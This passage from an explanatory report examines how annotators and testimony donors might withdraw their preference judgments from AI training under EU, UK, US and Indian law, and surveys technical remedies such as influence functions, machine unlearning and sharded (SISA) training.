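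Access to the model also matters. Reward models usually stay inside the lab, and the EDPB accepts that an internal model may need less testing than a public one, though regulators should also consider leaks. But if a lab uses direct preference optimisation and publishes the weights of both the policy model and the frozen copy it started from, anyone can calculate the reward scores.

The test requires the risk to be insignificant for every person, so a significant risk to one annotator could prevent the whole reward model from counting as anonymous. The other annotators would gain little, because each person's rights cover only data about that person. No court is known to have applied the test to a reward model.

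It is much clearer that a model is not anonymous when it is built to predict how a particular annotator would choose. The EDPB says that a model designed to provide personal data about people in its training set cannot be anonymous, such as one that imitates an individual's voice. A model that predicts the choices of worker 4711 is comparable, as long as someone can link the number to her.

### Her data in each place

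The table shows what the annotator could probably obtain under each legal basis if the lab can identify her and no exception to erasure applies.

| Where her judgments are | Consent | Legitimate interest | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's records | Deletion after withdrawal | Deletion after a successful objection | Deletion once the platform no longer needs them |
| The lab's stored comparisons | Deletion after withdrawal | Deletion after a successful objection | Does not apply, as the lab has no contract with her |
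| A published dataset | Deletion of the publisher's copy, and reasonable steps to tell others | The same, after a successful objection | Doubtful basis for publication |
| The reward model | Nothing, unless the scores expose her | The same, and the lab may cite the cost of retraining | Does not apply to the lab |
| The policy model | Nothing, unless it can reveal something about her | The same, and the lab may cite the cost of retraining | Does not apply to the lab |
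| A written rule, or a later model trained on outputs | Nothing, unless she is still recognisable | Nothing, unless she is still recognisable | Nothing, unless she is still recognisable |

The legal basis matters much more for stored records than for trained models. A policy model may well contain personal data about a politician whose biography appeared on thousands of web pages, but an annotator cannot use that fact to remove her influence, which is a slight tendency in the model to prefer some answers.

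A testimony donor has a better chance of making her withdrawal apply to the trained model. Her story about an abortion contains health data, so the developer probably needs her explicit consent, which she can withdraw. If the model can repeat enough of the story for a relative to recognise her, it contains data about her. After she withdraws, the developer would be processing those data without her consent, even though the original training was lawful. EU regulators also consider it unfair for a company to ask for consent and then switch to another legal basis when the person withdraws it.

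### How regulators expect developers to respond

The CNIL accepts that rights over trained models are hard to put into practice. It recommends retraining as the most effective remedy and allows a developer to handle several requests in one periodic retraining. If retraining would be disproportionate, or cannot happen within the GDPR's deadline for replies, the developer may instead filter the model's outputs, as long as users cannot easily get around the filter.

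Whether retraining is proportionate depends on the harm to the person and the cost to the company. In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase him from a large language model that correctly describes his office, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim, and the developer must propose a solution.

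Filters work for the insurance customer, and would work for the testimony donor, because a program can look for a passage and block it. They don't help the annotator, because her comparisons may have made the model a little more cautious in thousands of answers, none of which contains anything about her to block. The remaining option is retraining, which a regulator would probably find disproportionate for one per cent of the data.

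Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is more sceptical of filters. The ICO's *Generative AI fourth call for evidence* (2024) says explicitly that people's rights cover data from reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the consultation that followed, developers argued that retraining to remove one person's influence was impractical and that filters should be enough. Civil society groups replied that a developer unable to honour people's rights was running an unlawful model and should retrain it. The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* concludes that filters may not be enough, because the data stay in the model. It also notes that erasure is not an absolute right, and that developers had offered no verifiable evidence of practical ways to honour requests.

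The ICO also pointed out that if a whole group of people withdraws, the model may become less fair or less accurate, and the developer has to plan for that. With preference data, for instance, if all the annotators from one religious minority withdrew, the next reward model might be worse at judging answers about their faith.

The two regulators also differ in emphasis on Article 11, which lets a company discard identifying details it does not need. The CNIL accepts that this may prevent people from withdrawing later, as long as the company told them so beforehand and they agreed. The ICO warns companies not to use the article to avoid their obligations. For a consultation that anonymises its votes, the CNIL's advice supports a clear warning before people take part, while the ICO's supports giving them some way to identify their answers afterwards.

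None of this guidance was written with annotators in mind. The CNIL's *Annotating data* (2026) extends erasure to labels, but it addresses the rights of the person a label describes, such as a patient whose blood test a doctor has marked with a diagnosis. It mentions annotators' pay and psychological support only as information a company might give that person. According to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*, the CNIL planned to clarify how the GDPR applies to models that are not anonymous.

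The most useful suggestion for annotators may be a voluntary safeguard listed by the EDPB. A developer could wait for a reasonable period between collecting data and training on them, and let people opt out unconditionally during that time. If a vendor delivers comparisons weekly over six weeks, waiting another month would slow the lab down, but annotators who withdrew in that month would keep their judgments out of the reward model, the policy model and everything trained on either model's outputs.

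### When a regulator can order a model deleted

A withdrawal does not make earlier training unlawful. But if the training was unlawful from the start because the company had no valid legal basis, the EDPB says regulators may fine the company, temporarily restrict its processing or order it to erase the data concerned. If erasing only part of the dataset is not possible, they may order the company to delete the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, and regulators may take into account that the company could retrain the model instead.

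The consequences for later use of the model depend on who uses it and whether it still contains personal data. The EDPB considers three scenarios.

1. The developer uses its own model, which still contains the data. The regulator decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes this use unlawful too, and the earlier breach counts against a developer that relies on legitimate interest.
2. Another company uses the model, which still contains the data. That company should have checked beforehand whether the developer trained it lawfully, particularly if a court or regulator had already found a breach.
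3. The developer has made the model anonymous. The GDPR then does not apply to the model's operation, and the earlier breach does not affect it, although a regulator can still act against the original training.

The third scenario could leave an annotator with very little. If a lab trained a reward model on her comparisons without a legal basis, it could probably go on using the model after paying a fine, as long as the model reveals nothing about her. This makes sense for a law that protects people's data, but it also lets the lab keep the benefit of work it had no right to use.

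In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken that benefit away from several companies. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, which it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had to delete the photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with them. The FTC obtained similar terms in 2022 from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data collected from children, and in 2023 from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in its shops.

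These orders did not depend on whether anyone could extract personal data from the models, so a similar order would cover a reward model that European regulators would consider anonymous. But such an order requires a company to have broken the law, and individuals cannot demand one. An annotator who accepted Mechanical Turk's terms and later changed her mind would have no case. She might have one if a platform had promised not to sell her judgments for military use and then did so. The FTC said in 2022 that its consumer protection powers extend to gig workers. However, its best-known deletion orders concerned systems far smaller than a large language model.

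### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change the rules on which these rights depend. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The data protection part is not yet law, although the part that postponed deadlines in the AI Act is already in force. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU announced that the member states had agreed their position on the data protection part (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

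According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council's text adds an Article 88 bis to the GDPR, stating that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Many developers already do this, but the practice is legally disputed. Cornelißen adds that companies would still have to weigh their interest against those of the people concerned, and that safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis.

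If the final law says this, annotators whose platforms rely on a contract would gain a right to object that they do not have today. However, *AI* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, argues that the article would in effect presume that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, and that the reference to Article 21 only repeats an existing duty. If noyb is right about the reference, contract workers would gain nothing. The wording therefore matters more to annotators than to people whose web posts a company has scraped, because that company probably relies on legitimate interest, which already lets them object.

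The Council would also let companies keep sensitive data that incidentally end up in a training set, if removing them is technically impossible and the company stops them from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. This would not obviously help a lab that deliberately collects moral judgments about abortion. The Council's text confirms that pseudonymised data are not personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the person, much as the Court of Justice reasoned in *EDPS v SRB*. That would make it easier for a lab to refuse a request from an annotator whose name only the platform knows.

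Supporters say the package would reduce costs and legal uncertainty. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that its backers expect it to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. A clear legal basis could also help small developers, who cannot afford years of litigation over whether their training was lawful. Critics doubt that small European firms would benefit most, and noyb argues that the largest American companies would, because they hold the most data. Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that competitiveness requires dependable rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that by July 2026 industry was calling the reforms too slow, while digital rights groups were saying they went too far.

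The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would weaken employees' data rights, according to a European Trade Union Institute study that Turki reported on for netzpolitik.org in November 2026. The Council's version would also make it easier for companies to refuse access requests as unfounded or excessive, according to Cornelißen.

The text could still change considerably. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and it must do so before it can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission.

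### India's consent-based law

India, where organisations such as Karya recruit data workers, has built its data protection law around consent. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, discuss consent under section 6 of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 alongside the "legitimate uses" listed in section 7. That list has no equivalent of the open-ended "legitimate interests" basis in European law, so a company will usually need a person's consent to train a model on their personal data.

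An Indian annotator can withdraw consent as easily as she gave it. The company must then stop processing her data within a reasonable time, make its contractors stop too, and erase the data unless another law requires it to keep them. As in Europe, whatever it did before the withdrawal remains lawful. The Act does not say whether a trained model contains personal data, so she would face the same dispute about weights.

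A company may also not need her consent. Section 7 lets companies use data that a person has volunteered for a stated purpose, unless she has indicated that she does not agree, and it lets employers process data for employment purposes. A platform could argue that either provision covers comparisons its workers submit for pay, although the employment argument is weaker if it treats them as independent contractors. A separate exemption covers research and statistics that meet government standards and do not lead to decisions about particular people. Under the timetable the government published in November 2025, most of these duties take effect only in May 2027.

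## Taking one person's judgments out of a trained model

A developer may want to remove an annotator's judgments from a trained model even where the law does not require it, for instance because it promised her to do so. The developer could aim to delete information about her, so that nobody can recover her story, beliefs or choices from the model, or to undo her effect, so that the model behaves as it would have if she had never taken part.

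A developer can remove the information a model retains about a person without removing her influence on its behavior, or the reverse, though people often confuse the two aims. Suppose a developer removes every trace of a testimony donor's account of her abortion. The model may still respond more gently to other women because of what it learned from her, and she may be glad of that. The annotator's recipe comparisons leave almost no information about her to delete, but they still have some effect on which recipes the model recommends.

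### How much one judgment counts

Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 60 prefer answer A. A reward model that fits these votes exactly gives A a 60 per cent chance of being preferred. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap between the answers is ln(60/40), or about 0.405. If one of the 60 withdraws, the gap becomes ln(59/40), or about 0.389, and A's chance of being preferred drops only to 59.6 per cent.

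If only five people compare the answers and three prefer A, the gap is again 0.405, because three to two is the same ratio as 60 to 40. But if one of the three withdraws, the vote is tied and the gap falls to zero. Removing one vote changes the gap about 24 times as much here as it did with 100 people.

A real reward model uses the same weights for all pairs, so a judgment about one recipe also changes the scores of similar recipes. The effect of removing one person's judgments therefore depends on how many other people judged similar cases, and there may be no others if that person is the only annotator who reads Basque.

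Developers may not need several opinions on each case. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chatbots already in public use, describes reward models trained on one randomly chosen label per case. On test cases where several reviewers had agreed, these models picked the preferred answer 71 to 72.5 per cent of the time, up from about 67 per cent before training. A developer that can make progress with single labels has little reason to pay five people to judge each training case, so many cases may have only one person's judgment.

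### Exact removal

Exact removal means retraining to get the model that would have resulted without the withdrawn data. For the annotator with 2,000 comparisons, the developer would train a new reward model on the other 198,000. It would then take the language model as it was before preference training and train it again with the new reward model.

Refitting the reward model alone would change nothing for users, because the policy model was already trained using the old scores.

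Exact removal takes less computation for preference data than for a web page, because comparisons are used late in training. If the developer kept a copy of the language model from before preference training, it can start from that copy and skip the much longer stage in which the model learned to predict text. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), it needs only one new training run because there is no separate reward model. Removal is harder if the developer collected comparisons in rounds and used a model trained on the first round to write the answers for the second, because the annotator's early choices would have influenced which answers other people saw later.

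The developer also cannot work out how her judgments changed the finished weights and subtract that change. In reinforcement learning, each adjustment to the policy model's weights affects the answers it writes for the next adjustment. As *RL-IF* (2026) points out, changing a single training record can therefore change both the weights and the later answers on which the model trains.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each annotator's part of the training loss by a score for how reliable she is. They propose this to reduce noise, but a developer could also use the multiplier to handle withdrawals, setting it to zero for an annotator who withdraws or to one half for one who only wants to limit her influence. The change would take effect at the next training run.

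Even exact removal does not produce one correct model, because training usually involves some randomness. Two runs on the same 198,000 comparisons will usually give slightly different weights, and removing one ordinary comparison may change the weights less than repeating the run does. This is one reason removal is hard to prove.

### Estimating one person's influence

Before retraining, a developer might want to know whether the annotator's judgments made any noticeable difference. The direct test is to train the model with and without a given comparison and see how the results differ. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for each of 200,000 comparisons would take 200,001 training runs.

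Influence functions, a tool from 1970s statistics, estimate the effect without retraining. They calculate how the trained model would change if one record counted slightly more or less. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply them to reward models with this formula:

I(d) = −∇L(V)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

Here d is one comparison and V is a set of test comparisons that the developer trusts. ∇ℓ(d) gives the direction in which changing the weights increases the training error on d fastest, and ∇L(V) gives the same for the error on V. H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the finished weights. If it curves steeply, even a small change in the weights raises the total error a lot, so one record can move them only a little. A positive result means that giving d more weight would increase the error on V. Dividing the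 result by the number of training records and reversing the sign gives an estimate of the effect of removing d.

The example with 100 votes can be checked by hand because the gap is the only quantity to fit. One vote for A pulls on the gap with a strength of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the curvature is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Dividing 0.4 by 0.24 and then by 100 gives an estimated fall of 0.017, which puts the new gap at 0.389. This matches the exact answer to three decimal places. With five votes, the same calculation gives a fall of 0.333 and a new gap of 0.072, but the true gap is zero. Influence functions are least accurate for the people whose judgments change the model most. Adding up the estimates for all of one person's comparisons can produce the same kind of error.

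Min and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 of Anthropic's published comparisons, using a reward model with eight billion parameters. They altered 6.56 per cent of the labels to favour longer answers in one experiment and 4.17 per cent to favour flattering answers in another, then checked whether the influence scores identified the altered labels. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for the other methods they tried.

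They also applied the method to the original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most strongly flagged labels wrong, 38 right and 15 too close to call. The reviewers judged 13 wrong in a random sample of 100. The method is evidently useful for finding labels worth checking, but a developer that deleted every flagged label would also delete many good ones.

Such scores could support a contributor's right to be informed, because the developer could tell her which of her judgments seem to have mattered, and for what kind of question. But the answer would depend heavily on the test set. When Min and colleagues took their test comparisons from a different dataset, the score dropped to 0.620. A developer that tested an annotator's influence only on answers about recipes would not learn how she had influenced answers about abortion.

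The calculation is manageable for small models. Min and colleagues compressed the data for each comparison from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which let them prepare 100,000 comparisons in about 11 hours and then calculate the scores in 92 seconds. They warn that the error may grow with larger models, and that nobody can check it against exact results there because those would take too much computation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who didn't use such compression, needed about ten hours to score only 5,000 pairs on a model with one billion parameters. They also found that a pair that helps one model can harm another, so the developer would have to repeat the calculation for each new model.

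More encouragingly for withdrawal, their work shows that losing some preference data need not make a model worse. They used a faster scoring method to select the most useful 50 to 64 per cent of the pairs for each model, and models trained on only those pairs did better on average than models trained on all the data. But they dropped the pairs that scored as least useful, whereas people who withdraw may well have supplied some of the most useful ones.

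All these scores measure influence only on the reward model or on a model trained directly on comparisons. For the reinforcement learning stage, *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) estimates how each answer written by the policy model affects that model's next update. When a model was being trained to be less toxic, discarding the roughly half of answers with a harmful influence made training faster and more effective. *BXRL* (2026) notes that this approach misses an answer's effects on later rounds of training. The approach also scores the model's own answers rather than people's comparisons. To trace the annotator's effect on what users read, a developer would have to link her comparisons to changes in reward scores, and those changes to the model's answers over many rounds.

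### Unlearning without retraining

Approximate unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the withdrawn data. Most methods start from gradient ascent, which changes the weights in the direction that increases the error on a withdrawn record, the opposite of what ordinary training does.

Knowing when to stop gradient ascent is hard. In the example with 100 votes, removing one vote for A should lower the gap from 0.405 to 0.389. Gradient ascent on that vote lowers the gap but doesn't stop at 0.389. If it continues, the gap reaches zero and then turns negative, so that the model prefers B, the opposite of the annotator's preference. The gradient also grows along the way, because its size is 1 − P and P is falling.

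To stop at the right point, the developer has to know what the other 99 people chose, which can't be worked out from the gap alone. Both 60 votes out of 100 and three out of five produce a gap of 0.405, but after one withdrawal the correct gap is 0.389 in the first case and zero in the second. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves a general version of this point. For several standard learning methods, different datasets can produce the same model but require very different models after the same deletion, so an unlearning method that uses only the trained model and the records to remove can't work in every case.

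A developer could get around this by having the model retain more information about its training data. Radić and colleagues calculate how much more for a simple classifier that normally keeps a single boundary point. To support the removal of up to m records, it must retain at least on the order of m times as much information. The developer can instead keep the other contributors' records. Either way, honouring one person's withdrawal requires keeping more information about everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with the legal duty to delete data that a company no longer needs.

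Gradient ascent can also ruin a model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that it soon made language models produce gibberish, because the push continues at full strength after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer. Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is DPO without the chosen answer. It treats the text to be unlearned as a rejected answer and minimises this loss:

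(2/β) ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

In this formula, p is the probability the model gives to the text, p₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning, and β controls how quickly the push fades. With β set to 1, the push has dropped to 18 per cent of its original strength once the text is a tenth as likely as before. The researchers tested the method on models that had learned the biographies of 200 invented authors. Earlier methods struggled to unlearn even a tenth of the authors, whereas versions of NPO gave reasonable results for half. The loss needs only the data to be unlearned, but *CALIBURN* (2026) notes that developers often add data they want the model to retain, to protect its general knowledge.

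NPO suits a testimony donor better than an annotator. The donor wants the model to stop reproducing her text, and NPO makes the model less likely to produce it. The annotator only chose between two recipes, which a language model probably wrote. If she withdraws her choice of the first recipe, the developer should stop counting her vote. NPO would instead teach the model to avoid that recipe, even though it may be an excellent one that many other people would choose.

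### Unlearning comparisons from a reward model

In December 2025, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, described a method designed for comparisons. They argue that a developer can't unlearn a comparison directly from a policy model, since the comparison involves two answers and the policy model produces one. They therefore unlearn it from the reward model first and adjust the policy model afterwards. (A model trained with DPO does learn from pairs directly, so in principle a developer could run that training backwards, with the same problem of when to stop.)

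The researchers first had a trained model answer 500 prompts and used a separate reward model to pick out the unsatisfactory answers, which made up 24 to 29 per cent. For each one, they looked for the training comparisons most likely to have caused it. In one case, a user asked what to wear to an interview at a coffee shop, and the model suggested soft leggings or high-rise jeans. They traced this to a comparison in which someone had asked for comfortable, casual trousers and the annotator had preferred an answer recommending leggings. That choice was reasonable for the original question but led to bad advice about interviews.

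Next they applied gradient ascent to the comparisons they had found. There were 836 to 1,073 of these, depending on the experiment, or just over two per cent of the reward model's training data. Finally, they trained the policy model to score well with the altered reward model on the prompts it had answered badly, while penalising any change in its answers to the others.

Before the procedure, the models' answers beat those of the version without preference training 63 to 71 per cent of the time, according to separate reward models. Afterwards they won 75 to 79 per cent of the time. GPT-4, used as a second judge, also preferred the new answers. The models were small, with 1.3 to seven billion parameters, and all the judges were AI systems.

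But Liu and colleagues built the method to improve models, not to honour withdrawals. They choose comparisons that have a bad effect, whereas a withdrawal covers everything one person supplied, good or bad. They reject full retraining partly because it would remove a comparison's influence everywhere, including where it helps, but a contributor who withdraws wants all of that influence removed. The penalty on changing other answers would preserve much of it. Liu and colleagues also measured success by the quality of the answers, not by how closely the result matched a model trained without the comparisons.

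A developer could adapt the procedure by selecting records by person and dropping the penalty. To check whether the adapted version worked, the developer would still need to compare the resulting model with a retrained one, at least in trials.

For most people, removing their judgments might change the model too little to measure. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, also use unlearning to improve models, by removing examples of bad output. They found that one example had a nearly negligible effect on the weights, so they tested groups of 32. Removing a group sometimes improved the model's alignment with human preferences and sometimes worsened it. A user who withdraws a single thumbs-up would probably cause no detectable change. The annotator with 2,000 comparisons might cause one, but it would not necessarily be an improvement.

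### How well unlearning holds up

Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that unlearning hides information more often than it removes it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classifies most gradient-based methods as stopping a model from producing certain outputs without removing the information from its internal representations. According to *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), unlearning can make the last part of a language model, which turns its internal state into words, stop using information that the earlier parts still contain.

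Ordinary conversation can be enough to bring back unlearned information. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, found that models often produced information they had seemed to forget when asked once, if they were then asked to correct themselves or questioned over several turns. Stronger unlearning made this less likely, but often by making the model's behaviour rigid. A testimony donor's story could therefore reappear if it is still in the model.

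A little further training can also reverse unlearning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a model with six billion parameters, which scored 78.9 per cent on the material to be forgotten before unlearning. One version of gradient ascent reduced the score to between 66 and 71 per cent, and brief retraining on the same material raised it to about 77 per cent. A developer that has deleted the records would not retrain on them, but retraining on related or even unrelated data also restored some of the lost performance, more slowly. A routine update could therefore undo a withdrawal by accident.

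Successive unlearning requests cause more trouble than a single request. In experiments with up to 100 successive requests, Xu and colleagues found that a model's general abilities could collapse, in some cases beyond repair. They also found one case of seemingly permanent forgetting that left other abilities intact, so unlearning without this damage may be possible. Still, unlearning each person's data as soon as they withdraw it is the riskier approach. Developers can avoid this problem by collecting requests and retraining periodically, as France's CNIL allows.

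The damage to other knowledge varies greatly between methods. Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, tried to make a model with one billion parameters forget some of the invented authors. A basic method cut its score on general facts about the world from 48.7 per cent to 0.9 per cent. A method that changed only the most relevant parts of the model left the score at 42.7 per cent and also made the model forget more of the targeted material. With a larger model, the basic method reduced the score only from 86 to 79 per cent.

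The order of training also affects the result of unlearning. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, trained models on the same four datasets but placed the safety data first, second, third or last. They then unlearned the safety data with gradient ascent, NPO and a variant of NPO. The effect on mathematical ability varied by more than 20 per cent with the order. They also proved, for a simpler kind of model, that an unlearning procedure that uses only the data to be removed makes models trained in different orders diverge, so it cannot bring all of them to the result of retraining.

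Unlearning was slowest when the model had learned the safety data last. In one small model, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of a refusal by 7.9 when the safety data came first and by only 0.18 when it came last. Preference training usually comes near the end, so preference comparisons may be among the harder data to unlearn if the same pattern holds for them. A model that has unlearned its safety data is also less likely to refuse dangerous requests, so if many safety annotators withdrew at once, the developer would have to replace their judgments before releasing the new model.

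These studies mostly test facts, passages of text and refusals. It is easier to check whether a model can still state an invented author's birthplace than whether its outputs still slightly favour one annotator's taste. The findings are therefore a stronger warning to testimony donors, whose words could resurface, than to annotators, because the tests hardly measure what annotators would want removed. Before training, developers can prepare for withdrawals by dividing contributors into groups whose data is trained on separately, or by using differential privacy to limit each person's influence. Once a model is trained, they can only retrain it or use methods with these weaknesses.

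### Copies and descendants

Even perfect removal would change only the developer's own copy of the model. If the developer has published the weights, other people may have downloaded them, adapted them and passed them on. The developer can release a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it cannot alter the copies on their computers. Anyone with both versions could also compare them. If they differ mainly in their Basque answers, and only one annotator reads Basque, the comparison might reveal more about that annotator than either version would alone.

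Published comparisons spread in a similar way. Someone reformatted the comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, and Liu and colleagues trained reward models on the reformatted version. Min and colleagues trained other reward models on the same release. An annotator who worked for Anthropic at the time would have to trace her choices through each of these projects and any others she had never heard of.

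The tools used to remove withdrawn judgments can themselves have been trained on those judgments. In experiments on summaries, Liu and colleagues unlearned comparisons from a collection that OpenAI had published. To identify unsatisfactory summaries, they used a public reward model whose training data included that collection. A comparison could therefore be removed from one reward model and still affect which summaries another rated unsatisfactory.

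One person's judgments are harder to remove from models trained on another model's outputs. Suppose OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 without one annotator's comparisons. GPT-6 Astra, which learned partly from GPT-5.4's outputs, would not change unless OpenAI also regenerated those outputs and retrained GPT-6 Astra on them. OpenAI would also have to retrain any later models that had learned from GPT-6 Astra's outputs. It could not simply delete the annotator's part of the generated data, because she would not have written any of the sentences.

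AI-generated labels raise the same difficulty. *EditScore* (2025), a paper on image editing, describes two reward models trained on the same data, one with labels from GPT-4.1 and the other with labels from GPT-5. Their accuracy was almost equal (0.637 and 0.638), but the one trained on GPT-4.1's labels led to a better image-editing model, apparently because its scores varied more. An AI judge's tendencies can therefore affect a model in ways that an accuracy test misses. If those tendencies come from earlier human judgments, the new dataset would have no record of the people who made those judgments.

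A developer can at least record which written rule each AI-generated label serves. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) describes a way to generate pairs of answers from explicit standards and score whether the preference in each pair reflects the standard or something else, such as style. High-scoring pairs trained better models than the same number of low-scoring pairs. If the participants in a public consultation later rejected a rule they had helped to write, the developer could find the pairs generated for that rule and leave them out of the next training run. This would work for a group's rule but would not help an annotator whose old choices had influenced the AI judge itself.

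## Training methods that keep contributions separable

Removing an annotator's judgments from a finished model is hard because training has mixed them with everyone else's. A developer that expects withdrawals can prevent some of this mixing. It can train separate models on different people's data, keep a small deletable record of each person's preferences, or add enough random noise that no one person's data noticeably affects the model. It can also check permissions each time someone uses the model. These precautions burden the developer even if nobody withdraws.

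### Splitting the data into shards

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training.

1. Divide the training data into shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
3. Within a shard, add the data one slice at a time, and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
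4. To get a result, run all the models and take a majority vote or average their outputs.
5. When someone withdraws a record, go back to the copy saved before that record's slice and retrain that one model without it.

If each shard of the data trains a separate model, retraining the one model that used a record removes that record exactly, because the other models never used it. With 20 shards, withdrawing one record means retraining on about a twentieth of the data. Dividing each shard into slices saves less, speeding up a shard's retraining by at most 1.5 times on average.

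But people usually withdraw many records at once. Suppose someone made 50 judgments and the developer scattered all the data at random over 20 shards. The chance that a given shard contains none of her judgments is 0.95^50, or about 7.7 per cent, so the expected number of shards that do contain some is

20 × (1 − 0.95^50) ≈ 18.5

To remove one person's judgments, a developer that had kept them together in one shard would retrain only the model trained on that shard, while a developer that had spread them across shards would have to retrain nearly everything. For an annotator who contributed 2,000 of the 200,000 comparisons, keeping them together means retraining on the other 8,000 comparisons in her shard instead of on all 198,000 that remain.

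Sharding saves less retraining when several people withdraw together. If the work of 100 annotators is split across 20 shards, with five people's work in each, ten withdrawals in one batch would affect about eight shards. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once requests exceed about three times the number of shards. A developer that collects requests for a periodic retraining, as the CNIL allows, therefore saves less with SISA than one that handles each request as it arrives.

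### The loss of accuracy

Each model in SISA learns from less data, which reduces accuracy more on hard tasks. Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards with 50 slices each. SISA handled eight deletion requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records, and 18 requests 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster, and the share of photographs with the right category among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points.

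Most of the loss of accuracy disappeared in a test on another set of images, where every model started from one already trained on ImageNet. With ten shards, top-five accuracy fell by less than one percentage point and first-guess accuracy by about four. This is encouraging for preference data, because developers normally build a reward model from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text.

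The team also tried putting data from the people most likely to withdraw into a few small shards, so that most requests would affect the same models. Accuracy was 94.4 per cent, compared with 95.7 per cent with random shards. They warn that grouping data this way could make a model less fair, because people whom models already treat badly may be the most likely to leave.

Keeping each person's judgments together raises a similar problem. If only one annotator reads Basque, only one of the 20 reward models learns from her judgments of Basque answers, and the other 19 can outvote it. The developer could train another model to select which of the 20 to rely on for each question. Bourtoule and colleagues considered this, but it improved accuracy only modestly, and the extra model might also need retraining after a withdrawal.

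SISA suits a reward model better than a large policy model. Averaging the scores of 20 reward models is easy, and the developer mostly runs them during training. With policy models, the developer would have to run 20 large models for every user's question and find a way to combine their answers.

Even so, the developer must retrain the policy model after changing the reward model. That second step probably takes more compute, so SISA may save time mainly on the smaller part of the job. It is also worth using only if people withdraw fairly often. Bourtoule and colleagues cite experience at Google suggesting about one request per million records, and at that rate a developer with 200,000 comparisons could retrain everything when a request came. But annotators might leave in much larger numbers if, for example, they learned that a lab had taken on a military client.

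### Adding and subtracting one model per person

In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) train a separate copy of the same starting model on each person's data. The developer records how each person's data changed the weights, then adds all the changes to the original model. To remove someone, the developer subtracts that person's change, which leaves exactly the model that the remaining people's data would have produced.

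If 500 people withdrew one after another, this method would take 499 short training runs, each on one person's data. Full retraining after each withdrawal would take the equivalent of about 125,000 such runs. To save storage, the developer discards each person's change to the model after merging it, and recalculates it when that person asks to leave. The developer must therefore keep the person's data until then and repeat the original training exactly, on the same software and hardware.

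Adding many people's changes together can cancel out most of what each copy learned. With 200 invented authors, the merged model did no better on questions about them than the original model. Kuo and colleagues fixed this by storing a mask for each author that marks which weights to use. With the right mask, the probability the model gave to correct answers about an author rose to 99 per cent.

That remedy works when the developer knows whose mask to apply. It could suit a user who wants a chatbot adapted to her own taste. But annotators judge answers meant for strangers, and a stranger's question does not indicate which annotator's mask to apply. The tests also used small models, with 0.7 to 1.5 billion parameters, and did not include preference comparisons.

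### Experts that a developer can switch off

Some organisations won't hand over their documents, such as a newspaper's archive, but might let a model learn from them. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model designed for this situation. The model is a mixture of experts, a network in which each layer contains several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that chooses which experts process each piece of text.

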